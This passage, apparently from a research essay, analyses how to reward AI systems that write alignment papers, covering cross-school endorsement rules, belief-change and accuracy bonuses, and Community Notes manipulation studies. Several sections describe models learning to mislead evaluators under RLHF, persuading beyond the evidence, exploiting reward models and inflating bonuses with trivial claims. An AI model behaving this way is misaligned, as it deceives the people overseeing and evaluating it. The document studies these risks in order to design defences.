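Feliciani also distinguishes between wildcards that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions and those they use afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't yet know those opinions may waste the wildcard on a proposal that would have won anyway. Waiting can avoid that, but the reviewer may lose the nerve to back a risky proposal after hearing that everyone else dislikes it.

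Lane and colleagues measured how much other people's opinions affect reviewers. In two real grant competitions at an American medical school, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals, on a scale of 1 to 8 in one competition and 1 to 9 in the other. Most then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Reviewers who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposals' weaknesses.

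The asymmetry is less certain than these figures suggest. Only reviewers who had first given a middling score could be shown either higher or lower scores. These reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 points after seeing higher ones, although the gap was wider when Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's responses to different proposals.

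A cut of 0.76 points is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the empirical researchers saw the theorists' score of 0.10 and lowered their own by that much, the contested result's highest score would drop from 0.95 to about 0.85. The result would still rank first, but a less impressive contested paper might not.

Discussion can also correct mistakes. At the accelerator, the preference for similar founders disappeared once judges interviewed applicants together and discussed them before scoring. Fitzgerald and Ray found that companies the accelerator chose using these later scores were 14 percentage points less likely to go out of business than those it would have chosen using the earlier solo scores, though again only the first group had received the accelerator's help.

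For alignment research, raters could first record their quality scores without seeing anyone else's, then discuss soundness so that they can catch flaws others missed. The discussion wouldn't change a school's quality score, and the paper would lose its reward only if the discussion lowered a school's endorsement enough to fail the filter.

### Novel papers and novel proposals

Unusual work doesn't always fare worse in ordinary peer review. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that other papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32 percent of papers overall. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.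 Papers also did better if most of their references were conventional. The researchers couldn't trace about half of the papers rejected by *Cell*, one of the journals, so the analysis omits them, which adds some uncertainty.

The editors behaved as if they were applying a second score after the reviewers' check. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel. At *Cell*, the difference was 18 points. A developer could similarly let the schools judge soundness and then reward a quality that reviewers tend to undervalue.

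However, reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, so the study provides little evidence about contested work. A paper can combine ideas in an unusual way without challenging anyone's assumptions.

Studies of grant competitions have more often found a bias against novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour the explanation, from earlier theoretical work, that reviewers initially doubt surprising ideas and that grant applicants, unlike researchers submitting finished papers, have no results with which to persuade them. The choice of second score may therefore matter most when an AI system submits ideas or plans, as in the TIGER study and in Ye and Benton's experiment, because a sceptical school has no evidence that could change its mind. Asking for finished experiments would help with many disputes, but less with the contested true result, whose experiments are already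 finished.

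## Bonuses for work that changes raters' beliefs

A theorist who rates the contested true result 0.10 for value may still be less certain after reading it that its conclusion is wrong. Ratings of soundness and value don't capture that change. A belief-change bonus would give extra reward to work that changes the probability raters assign to a stated claim.

The bonus is meant to reward decisive work, which gives strong evidence for one side of a dispute between schools. If the evidence is strong, people who began on the other side should move toward that side. An accurate survey changes almost no one's beliefs, because experts already know what it contains. A one-school tract also changes its admirers' beliefs very little, because they already believed its conclusion, and a reader who starts at a probability of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05.

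In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, one of the system's designers, suggests that if opposing raters can't agree on a note, it might not have changed people's minds anyway. Coleman, another designer, adds that a correct note may not be worth showing if it won't inform anybody. They treat agreement across viewpoints as a sign that a note can inform both sides. A belief-change bonus would measure the effect on readers directly.

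### Measuring a change of mind

Raters need a claim specific enough to turn out true or false, such as "this training method will at least halve the rate of deception in a model trained with ten times as much computing power". Each rater writes down the probability that the claim is true. The developer then gives the paper to some randomly chosen raters and an unrelated text of similar length to the rest, and asks everyone for the probability again.

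The comparison group matters because people often change their answers when asked twice, and other news may reach them in the meantime. If readers of the paper go from 0.20 to 0.50 while the comparison group goes from 0.20 to 0.25, the paper gets credit for the extra 0.25.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure persuasion on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

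Their estimates come from thousands of conversations, but alignment research has far fewer experts. Suppose individual changes of mind have a standard deviation of 0.25. With five readers and five people in the comparison group, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true effect of 0.30 could easily be measured as 0.15 or 0.45. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 50 people in each group.

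Each expert can also give only one unbiased test per claim, because reading a draft changes the belief they bring to the next one. If a training method compares eight drafts and each needs five new readers from the opposing school, a single update requires 40 experts, perhaps more than the school has. In practice, a reward model would have to predict belief change from a modest number of real measurements.

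### Paying for distance or for accuracy

Suppose the contested true result raises its opponents' credence in a true claim from 0.20 to 0.50, and the persuasive but wrong paper raises its opponents' credence in a false claim from 0.20 to 0.60. A bonus equal to the size of the change would be 0.30 for the true result and 0.40 for the wrong paper.

Paying for accuracy requires waiting until somebody knows the answer. The usual tool is the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a person gave to whatever turned out to be correct:

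accuracy bonus = ln(probability of the correct answer after reading) − ln(probability of the correct answer before reading)

For the contested result, the correct answer is "true". Readers raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.50, so the bonus is ln(0.50 / 0.20) = +0.92. For the wrong paper, the correct answer is "false". Readers lowered its probability from 0.80 to 0.40, so the bonus is ln(0.40 / 0.80) = −0.69.

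Forecasters favour this score because people get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes a claim is 70 percent likely expects the best score by reporting 0.70. A developer could therefore pay the raters by the same formula for each answer, to give them a reason to report what they think.

The score also discourages papers that move the schools' beliefs further apart. If two schools both start at 0.50 and a paper moves one to 0.80 and the other to 0.20, the paper gets the full distance bonus because each school moved 0.30. But its average accuracy bonus is −0.22 whether the claim turns out to be true or false, because the school that moved the wrong way loses more than the other gains.

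One weakness is that the logarithm is very sensitive near zero. Moving a rater from 0.01 to 0.10 on a true claim earns +2.30, two and a half times as much as moving one from 0.20 to 0.50, so a few raters who report extreme probabilities could decide which papers get rewarded. The quadratic score avoids this by making the bonus the reduction in squared error, where the error is the gap between a probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). It gives +0.39 for the contested result, −0.32 for the wrong paper, and only +0.17 for the move from 0.01 to 0.10.

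### Claims that take years to settle

Both formulas can be computed only once the answer is known, and many alignment claims stay open for years. For example, nobody yet knows whether a method that keeps current models honest will work on far stronger ones. The developer will have finished training the model that wrote the paper before anyone finds out.

It is tempting to fill the gap with the raters' own opinion. If p₀ is the probability before reading and p₁ the probability after, the bonus that readers themselves would now expect is

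p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

This formula gives the bonus immediately, but it gives 0.22 to the contested result and 0.38 to the wrong paper. It treats the readers' new belief as correct, so it is only a more elaborate way of rewarding distance.

Claims about the near future are more useful. If the contested result is right, its method should also work on the next generation of models, and another team might be able to test that within a year. The developer could then use the outcome of that test to train a reward model that predicts the accuracy bonus of later papers. That reward model could be badly wrong about broad claims, because it would learn mainly from narrow ones, which people settle more quickly.

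Settled claims also provide a check on the whole scheme. Among claims that raters gave a probability of about 0.60 after reading, roughly 60 percent should turn out true. If only 30 percent do, the papers are persuading raters more than the evidence warrants. A hundred settled claims would be enough to detect a gap that large.

The model shouldn't choose the claims. If it did, it could look up an obscure fact, such as the number of layers in an old language model, and move every rater from 0.20 to 0.99. That would earn +1.60, more than the contested result. The schools could instead agree in advance on a list of claims to which they assign different probabilities.

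### Persuasion without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence that training on human judgement can produce persuasive errors. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing without getting better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percent on questions about long texts and 18 percent on programming problems.

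Those models were rewarded for approval. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) came closer to a bonus for changing beliefs, because it used a reward model to make chat models more persuasive. Their effect on people's attitudes grew by 2.32 percentage points, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. Training on examples instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no significant effect on persuasion. The loss of accuracy from the reward model was small, but a research model would go through many more rounds of optimisation, so its loss could be larger.

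By 2026 AI systems could persuade people better than specialists could. Hackenburg and colleagues matched them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. A distance bonus would have heavily rewarded those conversions, even though the researchers had assigned the positions beforehand and the AI system would have argued for whichever one it was given.

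Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to messages of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up, which suggests that they were largely unable to spot the false claims.

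Thirteen conditions is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. The participants were also members of the public who chatted for fifteen minutes, whereas an alignment expert can spend a day with a paper and check its references. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, but their knowledge gave them little protection.

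AI systems can be both persuasive and accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an automated check rated 95.7 percent of 12,681 chatbot claims as more likely accurate than not. In the experiment, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, even though both groups saw much the same material, with little difference in the number of claims per message or their accuracy. The label on a paper could therefore affect the bonus it receives from a developer.

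Warnings don't always work, however. *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI system. Their views shifted towards the system's, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Perhaps people resist arguments more readily than suggestions that become part of their own writing. Raters would be reading arguments, so the first experiment is the better guide, but neither experiment used experts.

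The direction in which raters' beliefs move also matters. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI system tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing political attitudes. The system lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days but showed no sign of being able to raise it. If experts react similarly, a model rewarded for how far it moves raters' beliefs would learn to spread doubt. For example, a model that lowers raters' confidence in a true claim from 0.90 to 0.70 scores 0.20 if the bonus measures distance moved, and −0.25 if it measures change in accuracy.

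Some evidence suggests that persuasion is harder outside experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world at all.

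That is reassuring about elections, but a panel of raters is much more like a study, because the developer pays the raters to read an argument to the end and asks for their opinion straight afterwards. Velez and colleagues' result still suggests that a model would gain little by hiding a slant in papers on other subjects, and that the developer should worry most about the paper that openly argues for the claim.

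### How often experts change their minds

A bonus can guide training only if experts sometimes change their beliefs, and on the largest questions they may hardly do so. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the probability at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 percent. After extended discussion, neither group had moved substantially towards the other's view.

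They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1 percentage point. An accuracy bonus on the main question would also be useless, because nobody would be alive to pay it if the worried group were right.

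Scientists do change their minds on narrower questions. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), Alex McDiarmid and colleagues recorded what psychologists believed about particular findings before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted. They changed them less than they should have under a statistical model that assumed they trusted the new results, but the researchers found no evidence that they became more critical of replications that contradicted their beliefs.

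A bonus would therefore push a model towards questions like the psychologists', where one good experiment shifts opinion. This is better than pushing it towards surveys. The contested true result is an intermediate case. Its experiments could shift a theorist's view on whether the method will work on the next generation of models, while barely changing their view of far stronger systems. Which of these changes counted would depend on the list of claims.

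### Limiting what persuasion can earn

Paying the bonus only to papers that pass the endorsement threshold keeps the tract from earning anything, however many readers it converts. It does nothing about the persuasive but wrong paper, which passes easily. Suppose the reward for passing papers is the highest quality score plus 0.2 times the bonus. Suppose also that the solid result moves raters from 0.60 to 0.65 on a true claim and the survey moves no one:

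| Paper | Quality alone | With distance bonus | With accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Solid result | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Contested true result | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

Even this small distance bonus lifts the wrong paper above the solid one once its weight reaches about 0.14. The accuracy bonus increases the solid paper's lead, but only after someone has established whether the claims are true.

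Capping the bonus limits the damage that any one paper can do. However, a cap of 0.30 on distance would make the contested and wrong papers tie, so the bonus would help less with choosing between them. With the logarithmic score, a cap on losses can also reward exaggeration. Suppose raters start at 0.50 on a claim that is 80 percent likely to be true, and a paper could move them to either 0.80 or 0.99. Without a cap, the accurate 0.80 earns +0.19 on average, while the exaggerated 0.99 earns −0.24 because it loses 3.91 if the claim is false. If losses are capped at 1, the exaggerated 0.99 earns +0.35 on average and becomes the better strategy. The quadratic score is already bounded, so it needs no cap. On average, it gives 0.09 for the accurate paper and 0.05 for the exaggerated one.

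Letting a critic reply before raters give their second probability is a more promising way to handle the wrong paper. If a critic finds the error and raters settle at 0.25, the distance bonus falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The contested result might lose less, since an objection the paper has already answered shouldn't move raters much. But a reply is an attempt to persuade, and an AI critic could overwhelm raters with dozens of weak objections to a sound paper. Hackenburg and colleagues' restricted condition suggests giving both sides the same short word limit and a limit on the number of claims.

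Measuring raters' beliefs a third time, some months later, would exclude some of the temporary effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An expert who has understood a good argument should retain more of the change than that, although nobody seems to have compared how quickly the effects of sound and unsound arguments fade. The comparison group would also need a third measurement, since everyone will have seen other research by then.

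Giving the bonus only after a successful replication provides the strongest protection where replication is possible. The second team should rebuild the experiment from its description, because rerunning the original code could reproduce the same subtle error. To save money, the developer could replicate a random tenth of the papers, so that every paper has some chance of being checked, and use the results to train the reward model. Replication can't help with conceptual research, and for the contested result it would confirm only the experiments that the theorists already accepted. Only a test on a stronger model would provide evidence about the disputed step.

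### Surprising ratings as a substitute

Another signal takes less work because it requires no second reading and no settled claim. The developer predicts how each school will rate a paper from its topic and conclusion, then rewards endorsement beyond that prediction. For example, if theorists usually give 0.25 to papers that argue from current models to much stronger ones, but give the contested result 0.55, the surprise is +0.30. The empirical school's approval adds nothing to the reward because it was predictable.

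Surprise is only weak evidence of a changed belief, since a theorist may endorse an unusually careful paper without accepting its conclusion. It also doesn't distinguish correct papers from wrong ones. If the theorists usually give 0.40 to papers on monitoring, the wrong paper's 0.70 is also a surprise of +0.30. A model could inflate surprise by giving a conventional paper a provocative conclusion in its summary, which would lower the predicted endorsement.

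During training, one reward model can't measure surprise by itself, so the developer would need two, one that sees only the topic and conclusion and one that reads the full paper. The difference between their predictions is the surprise, and training would push the model to exploit errors in both.

Surprise may be more useful for finding errors than for rewarding approval. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than predicted. In a standard example, 65 percent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 75 percent to say so. "No" gets 35 percent when people expected 25, so the method picks "no", which is correct. It works because those who know that the capital is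 Harrisburg also know how common the mistake is.

The case of the persuasive but wrong paper is similar. Suppose one reviewer in ten catches the error and guesses that 20 percent of reviewers will, while the other nine expect only 1 percent to report a serious error. The average prediction is 2.9 percent, but 10 percent actually report one, so the objection is surprisingly popular even though 90 percent of reviewers missed the error. A reviewer with a mistaken objection may be just as sure that others have overlooked it, so the result is better used as a reason to investigate the objection than as proof that it is correct. In a panel of 15, the result could also depend on just one or two reviewers.

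The "Incorrect" mark on Community Notes relies on a related idea, but a statistical model calculates the expected ratings from past ones, so no one has to guess what others will say. This approach would suit alignment research, where experts' time is scarce, as long as there are enough past ratings to learn how each expert tends to rate.

Either version depends on raters answering independently. Birdwatch waited 48 hours before publishing ratings. To make copying harder, Wojcik and colleagues judged raters' reliability using only ratings made before other people's were published.

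## Capture, vetoes and how the schools are drawn

Keeping ratings secret for 48 hours stops raters from copying each other, but a group can still agree beforehand how to vote. Alignment experts might be tempted to do this because their ratings help decide what AI systems will research. They can capture the reward by promoting work that suits their school or by blocking work that doesn't. Requiring every school's endorsement makes promotion much harder and blocking much easier.

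### One vote to block, five to promote

Suppose the developer averaged all 140 endorsements in the field of 100 empirical researchers, 20 interpretability researchers and 20 theorists. The one-school tract would score 0.73 and pass a threshold of 0.5, even if every vote was honest. The contested true result would score 0.82, and it would still score 0.74 if all 20 theorists gave it 0. Under this rule, the largest school mostly decides what passes, and a small school can block very little.

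Taking the lowest school average instead makes capture harder and vetoes easier. With five raters per school, two interpretability researchers and three theorists would have to give the tract dishonest top marks to get it past the threshold. A single theorist could block the contested result. If all five theorists would honestly give it 0.55 but one gives 0, their average falls to 0.44 and the paper earns nothing.

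Other papers are harder to block. If the theorists again start from equal scores, blocking either the solid result or the persuasive but wrong paper takes two of them, and blocking the survey takes three. Contested work is the easiest to veto because it starts closest to the threshold.

Blocking one paper also helps the others, because training compares each draft with its group's average. When the reward is the highest quality score and the tract gets 0, the five papers average 0.48, well above the survey's 0.30. If a theorist blocks the contested result, the average drops to 0.29. The survey is then slightly above average, so training makes surveys more likely.

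A soft gate limits the effect of a single vote. The fall from 0.55 to 0.44 would cut the contested result's reward from 0.59 to 0.34 rather than to zero. If all five theorists gave the result 0, it would earn almost nothing under either gate.

### How small a minority can block a note

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on the real platform. The researchers gave every note a true level of helpfulness so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

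Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm typically withheld more than 40 percent of the helpful notes. This rose above 80 percent when some raters were much more lenient than others. Sparse ratings seem to be an important cause. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, and the notes varied less in quality, the algorithm withheld only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who marked down any note that deserved to appear. When these made up about 12 percent of all raters and did this every time, the system published only unhelpful notes. Below 12 percent, the algorithm's filter for raters who often disagree with its verdicts caught most of the bad ones. Above that level, the bad raters changed the verdicts so much that they no longer looked inaccurate.

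In the simulation, bad raters who coordinated against one side's notes could block nearly all of that side's helpful notes while leaving other notes unaffected. This took about 20 percent of raters when the honest raters were not polarised, and as few as 5 percent when they were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to side. The simulated bad raters did little to get unhelpful notes published, but none of them were trying to.

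These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions. Each rater and note had a position on a single axis, the two sides were equal in size, and bad raters could recognise a helpful note. Truong and colleagues counted a note as published if it met the two basic conditions on i_n and f_n, and left out X's later safeguards. They consider this an easy test because the simulated world matches the algorithm's assumptions, while real disagreements are more complicated. A developer who already knows each rater's school would avoid some of the errors of inferring viewpoints, but would still face bad raters.

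People have organized campaigns to down-rate notes. The Telegram channel in the earlier example asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to down-rate a note that had corrected the channel owner's false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. In CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other such requests from this channel and a second one. It could not show that the subscribers' votes removed the note, and many displayed notes lose their status anyway.

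Chuai and colleagues provide broader evidence that a small group of raters can influence scores. Raters who usually disagreed with a note's author did most to lower the scores of vanished notes, yet they cast only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. Their ratings turned negative especially on notes that cited high-quality sources, so poor sourcing is an unlikely explanation. The data cannot distinguish personal bias from partisan disagreement or coordination, but a 0 lowers a paper's average by the same amount whether it is sincere or strategic.

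### Pretending to disagree

A group can also promote its own work by posing as its opponents. Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a coordinated group could build a false record of disagreement and then all endorse the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford University and X used real data to estimate how well this would work (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026). Fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. A handful could also push many published notes below it.

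Those figures apply to the core formula alone, and X has other defences. It looks for accounts whose ratings coincide suspiciously often. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but that does little against a group that already appears to be on both sides. Selvam and colleagues helped X add a check that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X asked people for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note.

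When researchers declare their own school, the equivalent trick is to join a rival one. An empirical researcher who registers as a theorist and sits on a panel of five theorists controls a fifth of the theorists' score. Alignment is a small field and people's publications show roughly what they believe, so an impostor would have trouble staying hidden. Researchers who sincerely work in both schools are a more common problem, and the developer could let each of them choose one school for a fixed period.

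A second score gives raters more ways to game the system. If the papers that pass are ranked by their highest quality score, a school can inflate its ratings. Standardising the scores corrects for raters who are generous to every paper, but a rater can still give 1 to one favourite and 0 to everything else. If papers earn a bonus for changing raters' beliefs, a rater who already gives a claim a probability of 0.50 could report 0.20 before reading and 0.50 afterwards, crediting the paper with a change that never happened. Paying raters for the accuracy of both answers discourages this, at least for claims that someone will eventually settle.

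The bonus is much harder to block than endorsement, because one stubborn rater can reduce that part of the reward but can't cancel it. If four raters move by 0.30 and a fifth refuses to move, the average change falls only to 0.24.

### Medians, random panels and written reasons

A reward model can give a small minority more power than it would have on random panels. Suppose a tenth of theorists always give 0 to papers that argue from current models to stronger ones, and the rest give them 0.55. A random panel of five includes at least one of these blockers 41 percent of the time, so 59 percent of such papers pass. A reward model that accurately predicts the theorists' average gives every such paper 0.495, so they all fail if there is a hard threshold of 0.5.

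Using each school's median instead of its average removes most of this power. A paper that every honest panellist scores at 0.55 fails only if at least three of the five panellists are blockers, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. A reward model trained to predict the median would predict 0.55, so the paper would pass.

The median helps less when honest raters are divided. In the earlier example, the five theorists gave the contested result 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The median is 0.5, so the paper only just passes, and any of the three most favourable theorists could block it by switching to 0. The other two can't change the median by lowering their scores. With an average, the theorist who honestly gave 0.4 could block the paper by giving 0, which would lower the average to 0.47.

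With five raters, the median can also stay high when two of them have found a fatal flaw. The developer could therefore ask anyone who scores a paper below, say, 0.3 to name a specific flaw, and have someone from another school check whether the complaint is concrete enough to investigate. The paper would wait while somebody looked into a concrete complaint, such as a bug in the code, but a low score based on a general dislike of evidence from current models would not count. These checks take experts' time, and a language model can produce a plausible complaint about almost any paper in seconds, so the developer should track how many of each rater's complaints turn out to be right.

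Random assignment stops blockers from choosing their targets. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X drew a random 1 percent of raters for each note, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same effect. Small schools get much less protection. If two theorists in a school of 50 want to block a paper, a random panel of five includes at least one of them 19 percent of the time. With two blockers in a school of 12, the figure is 68 percent.

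The developer could also give blocked papers a second random panel. If a tenth of theorists act as blockers, a single panel has a 41 percent chance of including at least one, but the chance that both panels do is about 17 percent. Each appeal requires five more readings. Weak papers would gain little from appealing, since the tract has less than a 1 percent chance of passing each time.

Rationing vetoes is a more drastic option. If the other two schools endorse 40 papers in a batch, the developer might let the theorists block only the eight they consider least sound. This would stop them from shutting down a whole line of research. But a batch might contain nine seriously flawed papers, or an AI system might write so many bad papers that the critics run out of vetoes. A veto should therefore not count towards the limit if it uncovers a confirmed error.

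For panels of five, the median combined with written objections looks like the best of these defences. It stops a lone rater from blocking a paper without giving a reason, but still lets them block it by pointing to a real mistake.

### Judging the raters

Developers can also look for bad raters in the voting records. Truong and colleagues found that coordinated blocking cut the published share of the targeted notes from around 20 percent to around 1 percent, so a sudden drop on one subject could be a sign of blocking. For alignment research, the developer could track how often each school rejects each kind of paper. It could also give raters two versions of the same study with opposite results. A rater who calls the method sound only when they like the result is probably not judging the method.

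Removing raters who often disagree with the final verdict is riskier. In Truong and colleagues' simulations of coordinated blocking, most of the raters removed this way were honest.

The people who remain may also change how they vote. In September 2022, Community Notes began requiring new contributors to build a record of agreeing with its verdicts before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the months before and after. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and that side became less extreme on average. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their inferred agreement with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

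Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters in the minority were conforming to protect their standing. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the month the "after" period begins, so other changes may explain part of the shift. However, raters who had experienced the policy change moved more than those who joined later, which supports the conformity explanation. On an alignment panel, a similar rule would encourage theorists to guess what the other schools will say, and their endorsement would then add almost no information.

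Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to raters who behave consistently, given their viewpoint and leniency. A persistent dissenter would keep their influence, and the method predicted unseen ratings better than X's own method. However, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object to such weighting because strict partisans are very predictable. When they calculated similar weights from X's data, raters with more extreme viewpoints got more influence.

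Their own method adds one number per rater to the Birdwatch formula:

rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

The new term, ρ_u, measures how closely a rater's scores follow a note's overall helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. A rater with ρ_u = 1 has normal influence, and one with ρ_u = 0.5 has about half. Goyal and colleagues inserted coordinated low ratings from groups of 10 to 80 real raters into 45 million real ratings. Their method reduced the damage to the targeted notes' scores by 8 to 39 percent compared with the standard formula.

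That is useful but far from complete protection. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly for a while to earn influence and then use it against a few targets. An honest expert who spots an error that everyone else has missed also looks unreliable until the others recognize it. On X that may take days, but in a dispute about future AI systems it could take years.

### The map of schools

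All these defences take the list of schools for granted, yet the list determines who has a veto. The same honest ratings can produce very different bridging scores if someone redraws it:

| Schools | Contested true result | One-school tract |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical, interpretability, theory | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Theory split into two schools | 0.38 | 0.15 or less |
| Interpretability and theory merged | 0.63 | 0.18 |
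| Empirical and interpretability merged | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the two theorists who liked the contested result form one school, with an average of 0.80, and the three who had doubts form another, with an average of 0.38. The result now fails, although no rating has changed. In the third row, it passes even with a threshold of 0.6. The tract fails under every version.

A faction that would be outvoted within its school has an incentive to declare itself a separate school, because it would then get its own veto. To discourage this, the developer could treat two groups as one school if their ratings nearly always move together, and settle the list of schools before anyone sees the papers.

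The developer could also miss a real division. Andreou and Sirivianos looked for such a division in Community Notes by refitting its formula to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint axes instead of one. The first axis corresponds roughly to left and right. They interpret the second, more tentatively, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

Their main evidence is that the second axis helps predict ratings outside the model's training data. On a later set of 55.7 million ratings, it reduced the error by 6.0 percent, while a third axis reduced it by only 0.3 percent. Raters' positions learned from eight other topics also helped predict how they would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine, so the second axis did not simply reflect the subject of a note.

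X rarely published notes that divided raters along the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically. X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some notes in the second group may simply be less helpful, so X may not have been wrong to suppress them. The notes also received low helpfulness scores in the two-axis version, so adding an axis would not get them published under the current rule. The second axis would show that people at one end of it support the notes, but X would still have to decide whether to count that support.

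Adding axes can also cause problems. Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might start looking for agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style. Goyal and colleagues point out that most raters score fewer than 1 percent of notes, so extra axes may pick up noise. Testing each new axis on unseen ratings, as Andreou and Sirivianos did, is a good way to address noise but only partly addresses differences in taste, since taste in humour may also predict unseen ratings.

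Alignment researchers may also be divided on a second question, such as how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive. If this division cut across all three schools and the developer gave every combination a veto, a panel of 15 would split into six groups of two or three raters. It would be better to require endorsement from each school and, separately, from each side of the timing dispute. That makes five conditions instead of six, and the two timing conditions would each depend on seven or eight raters.

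Declared schools suit a panel of a few dozen experts and are harder to manipulate through voting, but they go out of date as people change their minds. A reasonable compromise is to fix the list for a year and then test it against the accumulated ratings. A proposed new school would get a veto only if treating it separately improved predictions of its members' ratings on unseen papers.

Small schools need more raters rather than a lower threshold. X had published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the small number of ratings Greek notes receive, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent. They argue against lowering the threshold for such communities, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble where there are few raters. In a school of three theorists who would each honestly give 0.55, the average falls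 to 0.37 if one of them gives 0 instead. A developer might therefore require a school to have at least five active raters before it gets a veto, and let smaller groups submit written objections in the meantime.

The Community Notes formula places a new rater near the middle of the viewpoint axis, so their approval looks impartial and counts towards a note's helpfulness. Goyal and colleagues start newcomers with normal influence, but mention the stricter option of making them earn influence from zero. An alignment panel could record a newcomer's ratings but not count them until they have rated perhaps 20 papers that other members have also rated. That would prevent a sudden wave of recruits from swaying results immediately, but it would also delay the first new voices in a school that badly needs them.

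The developer can capture the reward too. Merging two critical schools would raise the contested result from 0.55 to 0.63 without any change in the ratings, and could also help a paper favourable to the developer's own methods. Publishing the list of schools and the anonymised ratings would let outsiders repeat the calculation with a different list. Outside researchers found the weaknesses described here because X publishes its code and ratings, but Selvam and colleagues note that the same openness helps attackers plan. Delaying publication would make the data less useful for influencing papers still under review.
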